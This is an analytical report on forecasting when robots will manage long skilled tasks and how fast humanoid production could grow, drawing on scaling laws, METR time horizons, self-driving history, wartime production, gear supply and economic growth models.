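To project robot skill into the early 2030s, forecasters have to estimate how many years it will take to get from today's robots, which can sort brackets, to much more capable ones that can spend a day replacing a pump. They can extend a measured trend, look at how long similar technologies took, or assume that AI will speed up the research. Each method involves choices that can move the date by years.

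### Choosing what to plot

At the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, a robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's record. The fastest robot a year earlier took more than 20 seconds. Understanding AI (2026), a newsletter, explains that sprint times are a poor guide to how well robots will do jobs, because the ground stays still when a robot runs on it, while most useful work involves objects that move or change shape when touched.

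Other measures are more relevant, but each has a weakness. Success on a fixed set of tasks is easy to compare between years, but it can't exceed 100%, and a robot that masters the set may still fail at other tasks. The length of the tasks a robot can finish has no such ceiling. The intervention rate is closest to what an employer pays for, although a company can lower it by choosing easier sites. Researchers get their smoothest curves by plotting a model's error against the data or computing power used to train it. Those curves contain no dates, so the forecaster also has to predict how fast either will grow.

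### Scaling laws for robots

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experimental results, that predicts a model's error from the amount of training. The most common form is a power law, in which each tenfold increase in data reduces the error by the same proportion.

*Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) fitted a power law to robot demonstrations. *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, published by the robotics company Generalist in November 2025, fitted one to hours of recorded manual work. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used video from cameras that people wore while working. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a model predicts the effect of a robot's movements on the scene. *The Curse of Precision* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) counted failures directly, in simulation.

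In the table, L is the model's error, X, D and N are amounts of data, C is computing power, and the other letters are constants.

| Source | Formula | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* | 1 − score = βX^α | 100,000 to 1 million demonstrations | Average score rose from 0.47 to 0.58 |
| Generalist | L = (D_c/D)^α | Up to 270,000 hours, 16 sets of tasks | Error fell on all 16 sets |
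| Zheng and colleagues | L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln D | 1,000 to 20,000 hours, five tasks | Average task completion rose from 0.30 to 0.71 |
| Zholus and colleagues | L = E + A·C^(α − γ ln C) | 2 × 10^19 to 9.5 × 10^22 operations, 12 kinds of robot | Largest model succeeded at 67% of grasps and 27% of pick-and-place attempts |
| Xu and colleagues | log(1 − success) = a log N + b | About 200 to 2,000 demonstrations, three tasks | a ran from −0.06 to −0.72, depending on the task and the precision required |

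Most of these tasks are done on a tabletop, and extending the curves can produce absurd results. In the first study, ten times as many demonstrations shrank the gap to a perfect score from 0.53 to 0.42. If every further tenfold increase shrank the gap by the same proportion, a score of 0.99 would take about 10^22 demonstrations. The formula from Zheng and colleagues errs in the opposite direction by predicting that error falls all the way to zero. They define D in hours, but the formula would then give an impossible negative error at 20,000 hours, so D is presumably in thousands of hours. Even then, the predicted error reaches zero at about three million hours, so the actual error must start falling more slowly before that point. Zheng and colleagues sensibly don't extrapolate beyond their data.

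A curve that fits existing results well can still be unreliable when extended to much more data. *LUCID* (2026) fitted five power laws, with exponents from 0.05 to 0.25, to results from 1,000 to 20,000 video clips. The five curves were nearly identical over that range but far apart at a thousand times the data. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that uncertainty about the exponent matters more the further the curve extends. If the exponent is off by 0.05, the projected error is off by about 12% at ten times the data and 41% at a thousand times. Borrowing an exponent from another project doesn't help, because *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* found that the constants in these power laws depend heavily on the task and the network's design.

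Zholus and colleagues tested their extrapolation by fitting four kinds of curve to their smaller models and checking which best predicted the two largest. An ordinary power law was two to three times further off than the best curve, whose exponent changes as computing power grows. The best curve also suggested that the models were close to the lowest error they could reach. But that minimum fell when the models were trained to predict ten steps ahead instead of two. A plateau in such a curve may therefore reflect a limit of one training method rather than of robots in general.

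Skills can also appear suddenly. In the same experiments, models learned to move the arm at around 10^20 training operations, but none could push an object towards a target until around 10^22. A forecaster tracking success at pushing would have seen only zeros until then. In a podcast, Epoch AI's Yafah Edelman expected annual growth in the computation used for the largest training runs to slow from fivefold to about 2.5- or threefold. If robot developers keep up with the largest AI companies, a tenfold increase would take them 1.4 years at fivefold growth and 2.5 years at 2.5-fold.

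*Teach and Grow* (2026) points out that existing scaling laws mostly cover training before deployment or extra computation during a single attempt, and leave out what a robot learns from its work after deployment. A large fleet that learned this way could therefore improve faster than any of these curves shows.

### The length of task a robot can finish

The evaluation group METR tracks how AI systems' 50% time horizons change over time. An AI's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the AI completes successfully half the time. METR (2026) estimates that this horizon doubles every 196 days for software tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found doubling times of two to six months for software, mathematics and science questions, but about 20 months for Tesla's driving software.

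For driving, METR took the average distance between disengagements, when the human takes over, and converted it into minutes at typical speeds. It multiplied the result by 0.69, because a system that fails at random at a steady rate has a 50% chance of lasting 0.69 times its average. The data come from Tesla owners, who might use the software only where they expect it to work. METR thinks Waymo, Google's former self-driving project, is probably far ahead of Tesla, but Waymo doesn't publish the data needed, so the 20-month estimate covers only Tesla's progress.

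Suppose robots now have a 50% horizon of ten minutes, the length of the longest task that the start-up Skild AI says its model can learn from one video. An eight-hour task is 48 times as long, or about 5.6 doublings away. Robots would reach that horizon at the end of 2029 at the software pace, or in spring 2036 at the driving pace. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), software horizons at 80% success are roughly a fifth as long as at 50%. If the same holds for robots, requiring 80% success delays the dates to early 2031 and early 2040.

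The ten-minute starting point is generous, since Skild's claim appears here without a success rate. It also leaves out the variation between tasks. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a robot might manage ten minutes of packing but only ten seconds of cable routing.

### From 99% to 99.99%

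A robot that handles one part a minute fails about five times in an eight-hour shift at 99% success, and about once in 21 shifts at 99.99%. The higher rate matters most where a failure stops the line. In April 2026, Generalist reported that its model GEN-1 averaged 99% on a chosen set of simple tasks, up from 64% for GEN-0 five months earlier. The company acknowledged that some tasks need a higher success rate.

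Going from 99% to 99.99% means a hundredfold cut in failures. With the exponents from Xu and colleagues, the data must grow by a factor of 100^(1/|a|). That is about 600 for the loosest of their peg-and-hole tasks, where a is −0.72, and about 520,000 for a tighter one, where a is −0.35. Generalist's data grew from 270,000 hours to about 500,000 in those five months, or 4.4-fold a year if the growth was exponential. Counting from April 2026, the projected dates are as follows:

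| Assumption | Time needed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Failures keep falling as fast as between GEN-0 and GEN-1 | 6 months | Late 2026 |
| a = −0.72, data grow 4.4-fold a year | 4.3 years | 2030 |
| a = −0.35, data grow 4.4-fold a year | 8.9 years | 2035 |
| Failures halve every 20 months, as in METR's driving data | 11 years | 2037 |
| a = −0.72, data grow by 10,000 hours a week | About 580 years | About 2600 |

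The last row is plausible. Generalist said in November 2025 that it was adding over 10,000 hours of data a week, and at that constant rate it would also have reached about half a million hours by April 2026. Two data points can't distinguish steady from exponential growth. More spending could speed up collection, however. Six hundred times Generalist's data is 300 million hours, which would cost $6 billion at $20 an hour. But the tighter task would take 260 billion hours, or 130 million people working full-time for a year.

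The first row probably overstates the pace. GEN-1 cut failures from 36% to 1% with less than twice the data, a far larger drop than any exponent in Xu and colleagues' results would allow, so most of the gain must have come from better methods. Such gains can be large, but their timing is hard to predict. Testing for a 99.99% success rate would also take time. In its longest published run, GEN-1 packed over 1,800 blocks without a failure, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.17%. By the same rule, supporting a 99.99% success rate would take about 30,000 blocks in a row without a failure.

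More data may never be enough for precise work. Xu and colleagues found that the number of demonstrations, N, needed to teach a robot to put a peg in a hole follows log N = m/(P − c) + n, where P is the gap between peg and hole, c is a limit that the robot system can't go below, and m and n are constants. In their set-up c was 2.35 millimetres, a much looser fit than many factory parts have. Adding a wrist camera or using better demonstrations lowered the limit. A forecaster who extrapolates only from the amount of data would miss both the limit and these ways to lower it.

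### Self-driving cars and delivery robots

Sceptics doubt that anyone can predict the last stretch of such a curve. In Asterisk, Timothy B. Lee recalls that Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, but that it was very hard to predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%. He proposes instead treating self-driving cars as a reference class, a set of past cases used to estimate how a new one will go.

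The history of self-driving cars suggests that a good demonstration is a poor guide to how soon a technology will be deployed. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks recalls a 1987 talk that showed a car driving itself on a freeway near Munich, and a 2012 ride on a Californian highway in a predecessor of Waymo's cars. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who led Google's project, said he was committed to ensuring that his 11-year-old son wouldn't need a driving licence. A year later Ford promised to mass-produce a car without a steering wheel by 2021, and Lyft's president expected autonomous cars to provide most of its rides within five years. As of 2026, Waymo has robotaxis in 11 cities, according to Understanding AI, but nobody can yet buy a fully self-driving car.

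The roboticists Stefanie Tellex and David Watkins write that robot manipulation now feels like self-driving did in 2015. If robots progress at the same pace, they would reach the equivalent of today's Waymo in 2037. Robots at that level would still use human help. Brooks describes three groups of people who support Waymo's cars: agents who talk to passengers, staff who can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light, and gig workers who shut doors that passengers leave open.

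Lee's other example is Starship, whose delivery robots are wheeled boxes that carry lunches at four miles an hour. When he saw them six years before the interview, they seemed ready to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee doesn't think they needed a technological breakthrough. He suspects that reliability, repairs, human labour and thin profits have held them back. Brooks says food-delivery robots involve at least three people per delivery, but he counts the customer who takes out the food, which is hardly evidence that automation has failed.

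Both examples are real, but sceptics picked them because they disappointed. Brooks co-founded a company that has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes, and his current company's warehouse robots work without remote operators. Using simple indoor wheeled robots as the reference class would give a much earlier date. Self-driving has also expanded quickly at times. Waymo served five major cities in 2025 and planned to double that in 2026. If it kept doubling every year, it would reach 40 cities in 2028 and 80 in 2029.

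### How Brooks's predictions have scored

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots and spaceflight, which he has reviewed every year since. In most of them he named a year before which something would not happen, and in a few he also named a year by which it would. In mid-2026 he scored several early, so none dated before 2030 are still open.

| Prediction | Date given in 2018 | Brooks's verdict in 2026 |
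|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Correct |
| A robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | Not before 2028 | Correct, with no solid demonstration of even one kind |
| A robot that carries a parcel from a vehicle into a house | Not before 2028 | Correct |
| A major city bans human-driven cars from a sizeable area | Not before 2027, but by 2031 | First date correct, second in "grave danger" |
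| Dexterous robot hands generally available | Not before 2030, but by 2040 | Open |

This is a good record against the optimism of 2018, but "not before" predictions are easy to get right. Someone who had written "not before 2100" beside every item would have done as well on the first three. Predicting that something will happen by a certain date is riskier, and the prediction on city bans suggests that Brooks can be too optimistic as well. He also scores his own predictions. For the taxi prediction, he relaxed the definition to include services with remote helpers, which made the event easier to achieve and so counted against him. Elsewhere he claims credit when a product arrives in a different form from the one its makers promised. The record shows that he is good at spotting hype, but it contains little evidence of how well he can predict when a technology will succeed.

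Understanding AI quotes his rule of thumb that a new technology rarely reaches a deployed robot within ten years of its first laboratory demonstration. By that rule, the household tasks that Physical Intelligence demonstrated around the end of 2025 would reach deployed robots in about 2035. Some systems are already being deployed sooner. Understanding AI's reporter saw a Galbot robot picking boxes in a working pharmaceutical warehouse, although it took about 40 seconds per item.

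### Whether general-purpose learning breaks the comparison

Ajeya Cotra, who argues the other side in Asterisk, replies that self-driving cars encounter a wide range of situations but are still specialised machines that can only drive. AI learned coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time by training on a broad mixture of tasks, and Cotra expects physical work to follow the same pattern. If that happens, robots would learn many jobs together, and the years engineers spent on driving alone would be a poor guide to robots' progress.

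The amount of data needed to learn a new task provides some support for this. Physical Intelligence used 176 successful examples, or about eight hours of data, to teach a robot to turn a sock inside out. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reported in August 2026 that a new model succeeded in 59% of attempts at ten new tasks after a single demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds. With five minutes of data per task and a brief round of training, the success rate rose to 83%. These tasks were shorter and simpler than turning the sock, so the comparison overstates the fall in data needed. But the model had no special training in learning from one example, which suggests that broad practice produces some general ability.

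Progress on harder tasks has been less even. Physical Intelligence took three and a half months to demonstrate ten of the 15 challenges in the set that included the peanut butter task. Benjie Holson, the roboticist who designed that set, released a harder one in January 2026 that included making a bed and hammering a nail. More than seven months later, Understanding AI knew of no announced solution to any of the harder challenges. Galbot's robot still needed training for every new product, though only five minutes of it.

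Cotra's argument also addresses only part of the delay, because better learning would help with the rare situations that slowed Waymo but not with legal disputes, fleet maintenance or Starship's thin profits. Robots' mistakes are less likely to kill someone than cars' mistakes, so a factory can start using robots at a lower success rate. The self-driving comparison is therefore a better guide to how slowly robots might spread than to when they will first be able to do a job.

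### Adding a speed-up from automated research

If robotics needs R more years at its ordinary pace and AI makes the research s times as fast, it needs R/s years. The difficulty is choosing s, because AI may speed up only some of the work. Suppose thinking, coding and simulation take up a share f of the research time, and AI makes that share k times as fast while physical work continues as before. The overall speed-up is then:

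s = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

If physical work takes half the time and AI does the rest ten times as fast, the overall speed-up is about 1.8 times, and it can't exceed two times however fast the AI works. If physical work takes a tenth of the time, the same AI gives a speed-up of about 5.3 times, and the limit is ten.

*AI 2027* requires a far larger speed-up than this, since its slowdown ending allows only a month between superintelligence and robots with human dexterity. If ordinary research would have taken another ten years, finishing in a month is a 120-fold speed-up, which is possible only if physical work takes up less than 1% of those ten years. Even allowing a year, because earlier AIs had already begun the work, requires a tenfold speed-up.

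The best evidence for a large s is GEN-1, because most of its gain came from better methods, which AI researchers might find sooner. Tests that don't need a robot would also help. Zholus and colleagues found that one such measure, a model's prediction error, was strongly correlated with how well the model controlled a robot, and Zheng and colleagues found something similar. An AI could use such a measure to discard most bad ideas before trying them on hardware. But a reliable measure isn't always available. Xu and colleagues found that the error in copying an expert's movements didn't reliably track success at precise tasks, so they had to count successes.

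Data collection is slow but can run in parallel. Generalist records its training data with wearable devices on people, so it can collect more by recruiting more people, without waiting for more robots. Training also takes time. GEN-1.5 had been training for over eight months when Generalist announced it, and it was still improving.

Finding hardware faults is harder to speed up. Agility Robotics found that some of its humanoids began to fall over when they crouched after they had been in use for a while. A circuit board in the leg had flexed over thousands of steps until a cable came loose, and engineers could not find this fault until a robot had taken those steps. Heat management has improved at an ordinary pace. An analyst at SemiAnalysis said that a Unitree G1 carrying a light box could once work for about five minutes before resting for at least thirty, and can now work for five to fifteen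 minutes with a ten-minute rest. That is useful progress over a year or two, but it does not suggest that hardware is about to improve a hundred times faster.

### Why the dates differ

The following table uses Kokotajlo's median date for automated AI research, the end of 2028, as the start of any speed-up.

| Method | What it dates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trend at the software pace | Eight-hour physical tasks, done half the time | End of 2029 |
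| Trend at the driving pace | The same | Spring 2036 |
| Driving pace, doubled from 2029 | The same | Mid-2032 |
| Driving pace, five times as fast from 2029 | The same | Mid-2030 |
| Self-driving as reference class | A limited service with remote helpers | 2037 |

The first four dates differ only in the assumed pace. The last is late partly because it is for a different milestone, a service that customers already use. Cotra and Lee differ even more on the stronger goal of AI that can sustain itself without people. Cotra thinks it more likely than not within ten years, while Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty and has a median of fifty. They could agree on every current robot score and still disagree about the date, because they expect different paths to that goal. Cotra expects large gains in general intelligence and simultaneous automation of software and physical work. Lee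 expects a wait for a cheap, durable prototype, then another 10 to 20 years for mass production.

For skill alone, a date in the early 2030s requires a less extreme scenario than *AI 2027*, but it depends heavily on when the speed-up starts. Suppose the goal is for robots to finish eight-hour tasks four times in five by the end of 2032, and that at the driving pace they would get there in early 2040. If AI research is automated by the end of 2028, robotics must progress about 2.8 times as fast from then on, which is possible only if physical work takes up no more than 36% of the research time. If automation comes two years later, robotics must progress about 4.5 times as fast, and physical work can take up no more than 22% of the time.

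## Checking whether enough robots could be built

Even if a robot could do a day's skilled work in 2030, it would change little until factories had made millions like it. In April 2026, Denain and Rivière estimated how quickly factories could make that many. They assumed that robots suddenly became able to do most manual tasks, so that demand was almost unlimited, and that ordinary engineers, managers and workers ran the factories.

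### Extending the trend to 2031

Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, by Denain and Rivière's estimate, and output had been doubling every six months since 2022. Six more years at that pace means twelve doublings:

16,000 × 2^12 ≈ 66 million humanoids in 2031

Denain and Rivière's own projection is about 75 million, which corresponds to a doubling time only three days shorter. They call it speculative because growing from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than growing from 500,000 to a million, and because most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or marketing. Denain and Rivière trust the trend for four-legged robots more, since customers buy those for inspection and security work. Manufacturers made 81,000 four-legged robots in 2025, and output doubles every ten months. If humanoid production grew at that pace, factories would make about 2.4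 million in 2031.

The six-month doubling trend, which requires about 64,000 humanoids in 2026, has roughly held so far. Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) cites estimates by the market research firm Counterpoint that more than 16,000 were shipped in the third quarter and more than 38,000 in the first nine months. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000 and the doubling time just under seven months. But most of the recent growth came from robots that serve the public in parks, shops and similar places, which is weak evidence that factories will want humanoids in large numbers.

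Shipment counts differ widely. For the first half of 2026, TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives about 19,100 worldwide and Counterpoint Research (2026) gives more than 22,000, while Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, cite an industry report of over 40,000 from China alone. If the true number is twice as high, the projection reaches any given total only one doubling, or six months, sooner. An error in the doubling time changes the projection far more, as the drop from 66 million to 2.4 million shows.

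### Wartime production as a reference class

Denain and Rivière looked for past cases in which demand for a manufactured product suddenly jumped. For each case, they compared the factor by which output grew in a year before the jump with the same factor after it. The last column shows the ratio of the two factors.

| Case | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
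| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small camera-guided drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Denain and Rivière estimate that a jump in demand multiplies annual growth by 1.4 to 2.2, the range for the most comparable cases once the best and worst results are left out. They assume that by the end of 2027 humanoid output will be about 200,000 a year and its growth will have slowed to a doubling every nine months, and that demand will then jump. Doubling every nine months is 2.5-fold growth a year. Multiplying that by 1.4 to 2.2 gives 3.5- to 5.5-fold growth a year, which would bring output to between 9 and 34 million a year after three years. Denain and Rivière give the range as roughly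 10 to 30 million.

The upper end needs three consecutive years of faster growth than any case in the table. American tanks are the closest match, because their output was already growing about as fast as humanoid output would be. At the tanks' later growth rate, humanoid production would reach 18 million a year. It is hard to say whether wartime production is too generous a comparison. Governments could order car makers to build tanks, and nobody could order them to build robots in peacetime. But a machine that replaces workers might attract more private investment than any weapon did.

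### Time to build the factories

A jump in demand for robots can't be met until there are factories to make them. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is realistic in China if funding is not a constraint. Comparable projects elsewhere usually take two years or more. Converting an existing American car plant takes six to ten months, so conversion would probably come first in the West.

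Denain and Rivière base their estimate of the floor space on RoboFab, the factory where Agility Robotics makes its humanoids. It covers 70,000 square feet and has a target of 10,000 robots a year. They assume that it will reach 60% of the target, or about 0.09 robots per square foot. Ten million robots a year would then need about 110 million square feet, or about twenty plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building the plants would take about 40,000 people, and another 40,000 to 120,000 would work in them.

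The estimate relies on RoboFab making 6,000 robots a year, at least twelve times what it has achieved so far (150 to 500 a year). Car factories make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot a year, which suggests that the assumed output per square foot is reasonable for a mature plant. The staffing figure is less reliable. RoboFab plans to employ 500 people, and at that ratio, making ten million robots a year would take more than 800,000 workers. Large factories should need far fewer people per robot, and even 800,000 is a small share of the world's factory workers, so a labour shortage is unlikely to stop production.

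### Precision gears

The humanoid part in shortest supply is the reducer, a set of precision gears between a motor and a joint. Electric motors spin fast but with little turning force, and a reducer lowers the speed and raises the force so that a small motor can lift a heavy leg. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers. The planetary type carries the load in the thighs. Manufacturers worldwide make about three million of these a year, and each humanoid in Denain and Rivière's parts list uses six, which limits production to 500,000 humanoids a year. Manufacturers also make two million a year of another type, common in elbows, and each robot uses four, so the limit is the same.

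Other parts would run short later. The current supply of torque sensors would be enough for 1.25 million humanoids a year, and the supply of servo motors for about 4.5 million. Cameras and batteries are so plentiful that robots would hardly affect their markets. All these limits assume that robot makers get the world's entire supply, so the real limits are lower.

If humanoid output doubled every six months, it would reach 500,000 a year around the end of 2027. Doubling the supply of reducers would then sustain that growth for only another six months. Denain and Rivière expect current expansion plans to double supply by 2028 and quadruple it by 2030. They think supply could grow 10- to 30-fold if demand jumped, because reducer makers work to tolerances of micrometres and don't need the clean rooms that chip factories do. Chinese firms are also expanding quickly at low margins.

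The parts list is for a fairly basic robot without very dexterous hands. The best current hands have about 22 driven joints each. If each joint had its own strain wave gear (a compact reducer), a robot would need 56 of these gears instead of 12, and present supply would be enough for only about 210,000 humanoids a year. Designers can avoid some of the extra strain wave gears by using tendons or simpler gears in the fingers. But anyone who forecasts both very dexterous hands and very high production has to explain where the small gears would come from, especially if hands wear out and need replacing several times a year.

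### Why the constrained estimate is so much lower

Denain and Rivière consider both factories and gears to estimate how many humanoids a year the world could be making at the end of 2030 if demand jumped at the end of 2027. They regard 1.5 to 3 million as clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million as plausible. They think anything above 15 million would require things to go unusually well.

The naive estimate of 66 million covers all of 2031, so it isn't directly comparable. On the same trend, the rate at the end of 2030 would be about 33 million a year.

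| Assumption | Humanoids a year at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|
| Output keeps doubling every six months | 33 million |
| Growth slows to nine-month doublings by the end of 2027, with no jump in demand | 3.2 million |
| The same slowdown, then a jump in demand and wartime growth | 10 to 30 million |
| The same jump, limited by factories and gears | 5 to 10 million plausible, 1.5 to 3 million clearly achievable |

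Most of the difference comes from the assumption that the present boom will cool, which is a judgement about demand, not physical limits. Much of the rest comes from the time needed to build factories, which would take up most of 2028 and leave about two years of production at full speed. Output would have to grow five- to sevenfold a year to get from 200,000 to between 5 and 10 million in two years. That is again faster than any of the wartime cases, although many factories opening at once could produce such a jump. Reaching 1.5 to 3 million would require growth of only about three- to fourfold a year, so that range is safer for checking a scenario.

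By this standard, humanoids alone could not reach the million robots a month that *AI 2027* forecasts by the end of 2028, though that figure includes other machines. The 80 million American robots in *AI 2040* would also be hard to reach. If the world were making ten million humanoids a year at the end of 2030 and tripled its output every year after that, it would have about 80 million in total by the end of 2032, and all of them would have to be in the United States to meet the forecast.

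### Sales forecasts from banks and consultancies

Banks and research firms forecast smaller numbers. JPMorgan expects American production of 300,000 to 400,000 by 2030 and 1.5 million by 2035 (Gunn, 2026, *US humanoid robot production could hit 400,000 units by 2030, JPMorgan says*). TechNode reports a forecast of 500,000 worldwide by 2030. If both are annual figures, American factories would make 60% to 80% of the world's humanoids by 2030. Chinese companies now ship 97% of them, so at least one of the forecasts is probably far off.

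Analysts also revise these numbers quickly. In early June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Morgan Stanley expected sales of about 28,000 humanoids in China that year. By 1 July, the bank had raised its forecast to 50,000 (Liao, 2026). A forecast that changes by almost 80% halfway through the year it covers is a poor guide to 2035. Sales forecasts, like shipment counts, also measure demand for robots rather than their skill.

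### Robots that build robots

Denain and Rivière mostly leave out robots that help to make more robots. Forethought and Binder both estimate how fast robot production could grow this way, but they assume that AI can already operate robots that do physical work as well as people, so their results are not evidence that AI will reach that level.

One of Forethought's two methods compares the value of what factories produce with the cost of the factories themselves. In 2022, American manufacturers produced output worth about 48% of the value of their buildings and equipment, so they would take about two years to make new equipment of equal value. Forethought expects good AI management to shorten this to a year or less.

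The other method starts from the $100,000 robot that earns back its price in five months, then corrects for two costs. The price of a robot today includes only a small part of the factory's cost, because the owner spreads that cost over perhaps ten years. Doubling the number of robots within a year would mean paying for a whole new set of factories in that year, which makes this part of the cost ten times as high. Building fast is also expensive, and doubling in five months would mean finishing factories in weeks. These corrections lengthen the doubling time to one or two years, and savings on human planning and management shorten it to about one year.

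Binder's calculation in AI Frontiers covers the whole economy. It uses input-output tables, in which the US government records what each of 402 industries buys from the others. The entry for aluminium smelting, for example, includes electricity, ore and machining. Other tables list the equipment and buildings that each industry owns.

A made-up economy with a single all-purpose product shows the principle. Suppose that $100 of this product, used as machinery, makes $150 of it a year. Production uses up $60 as material and fuel, and $20 replaces worn-out machinery. The remaining $70 becomes new machinery, so the economy grows at 70% a year and doubles in about a year. With many industries, the same bookkeeping becomes

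x = Ax + Dx + gKx

where x lists the output of every industry, A the inputs each needs per unit of output, D the replacement of worn-out equipment, K the equipment and buildings each needs, and g the growth rate. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the highest g at which all the industries can grow together. In Binder's version, robots and computers take the place of workers and count as equipment.

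By this calculation, the economy would double roughly every year with 2017 production methods, or in well under two years allowing for construction delays. An economy that consumed half its output would double every 20 months, and one that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one. Making robots and chips ten times as expensive hardly changes the result, because they are a small part of what the economy has to build. Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four fifths of what it produces and extra factories would lack workers.

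The method has a good record in ordinary conditions, but nobody has been able to test it on an economy without workers. In 1945 its inventor, Wassily Leontief, used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he was within a couple of percentage points. Binder's agreement with Forethought also adds less support than it seems, because Forethought credits him with suggesting its comparison of output with equipment. The forum user who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, commented that his analyses show such growth is possible but "say very little about its likelihood".

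Humanoid output now doubles every six months, rather than every year, because the makers are so small that their purchases of parts, machine tools and labour barely affect the wider economy. Once robots number in the tens of millions, the industries that supply them must grow too, and the slower yearly rate applies. Binder expects a start-up period. He thinks that even if AGI arrived today, electricity generation would take about four years to double, then two more to double again.

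Suppose the world had ten million capable robots at the end of 2030, which is generous by Denain and Rivière's estimates. If that number doubled every year, it would reach a billion in the summer of 2037. Forethought expects growth to accelerate as robots become cheaper to make. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, one of the cases it considers, the number would reach a billion in the autumn of 2035. The main text of Forethought's note puts the first doubling at about a year, but its appendix ends with an estimate of "a few years". If every doubling took three years, the world wouldn't have a billion robots until about 2050.

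### How soon a robot pays for itself

Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks by working around the clock, replacing labour that costs $30 an hour. The arithmetic is right, since 168 hours a week at $30 an hour is $5,040, or about $30,000 in six weeks. But the calculation assumes that the robot works at human speed and never stops. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, reports that the founder of the robot maker UBTech considers humanoids in factories about half as efficient as people. The following table shows the result under less favourable assumptions.

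| Assumption | Earnings a week | Time to pay for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Human speed, never stops | $5,040 | 6 weeks |
| 40% of human speed, runs 60% of the time | $1,210 | 25 weeks |
| The same, with remote help at $5 for each hour it runs | $706 | 43 weeks |
| 40% of human speed, one 40-hour shift a week, no help | $480 | 63 weeks |

Most companies would still gladly buy a machine that paid for itself in 25 weeks, so the slower robot could also cause a jump in demand. Repair costs could prevent that. At 40% of human speed, the robot earns $12 for each hour it runs. If replacing worn-out hands cost $13 an hour, as in the earlier example, the robot would never pay for itself, though a slower robot would probably wear out its hands more slowly.

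The first buyers also benefit most, because they replace labour at today's wages. If robots became common enough to lower the price of that labour to $10 an hour, the 25 weeks would rise to 74.

### When one task in twenty still needs a person

Binder also considers what happens if robots can't do everything. If people must still do one task in twenty, those who did the other nineteen can move to it. Output can then grow to twenty times its present level before the economy runs short of workers again. If output doubles every year, that takes a little over four years, and Binder expects machines to have learned the last tasks by then.

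This is a good answer to the claim that a single task robots can't do would stop growth altogether. But the factor of twenty holds only if the one task in twenty left to people takes up 5% of working hours. Robots will probably master the easiest tasks first, and if the remaining tasks take up 15% of today's working hours, output can grow less than sevenfold. Travel time also matters. If each job for a person is a ten-minute repair at a different remote mine, and the journey takes as long as the repair, the limit falls from twenty to ten.

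The reasoning fails most badly when the freed workers can't do the work that remains. Suppose the last task is repairing high-voltage equipment, and only 10% of workers can learn it in time. If the task used to take 5% of workers, output can only double. In the first years of a robot boom, the scarce workers may be the technicians who set up the machines that cut precision gears, and displaced warehouse workers can't replace them within a few months.

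## Asking experts and forecasting platforms

Estimates of robot skill, hand durability and gear supply all depend partly on judgement. To avoid relying on one person, researchers can ask many people for a probability or a date, combine the answers, and later score them against what happened. Surveys and forecasting platforms have done this for several robot questions, most with deadlines in 2030 or later.

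### Turning a capability into a question

The forecast "robots will be able to do housework" is too vague to score. The question writer first has to specify details such as the tasks, the success rate and the human help allowed, and say who will judge the result. Staff at Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, apply written resolution criteria. On Manifold, a market where people bet play money, the person who wrote the question usually decides.

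A survey can ask people to predict how a future panel of experts will judge AI's progress. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, gave respondents three descriptions of AI in 2030 and asked how likely it was that most experts on a panel would pick each one as the best match for reality. This method can cover abilities that are hard to measure, but respondents have to predict the experts' opinions as well as the technology's progress.

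The survey covered what AI could do, whether or not anyone used it. A robot that worked as cheaply and reliably as people do today would count even if regulation kept it out of homes.

### Who answers, and how their answers become one number

Karger and colleagues used answers from 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions. Most earned the title by finishing in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency.

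The survey took eight hours on average and experts earned $100 an hour, so their answers were probably more considered than those in a quick poll. But only 147 of the 4,866 experts contacted (about 3%) finished it. The economists who took part were less experienced and more often European than those invited, so Karger and colleagues gave extra weight to the underrepresented groups. This can't correct for differences in opinion between participants and non-participants in the same group. For example, people who expect a lot from AI may have been more willing to spend eight hours on the survey.

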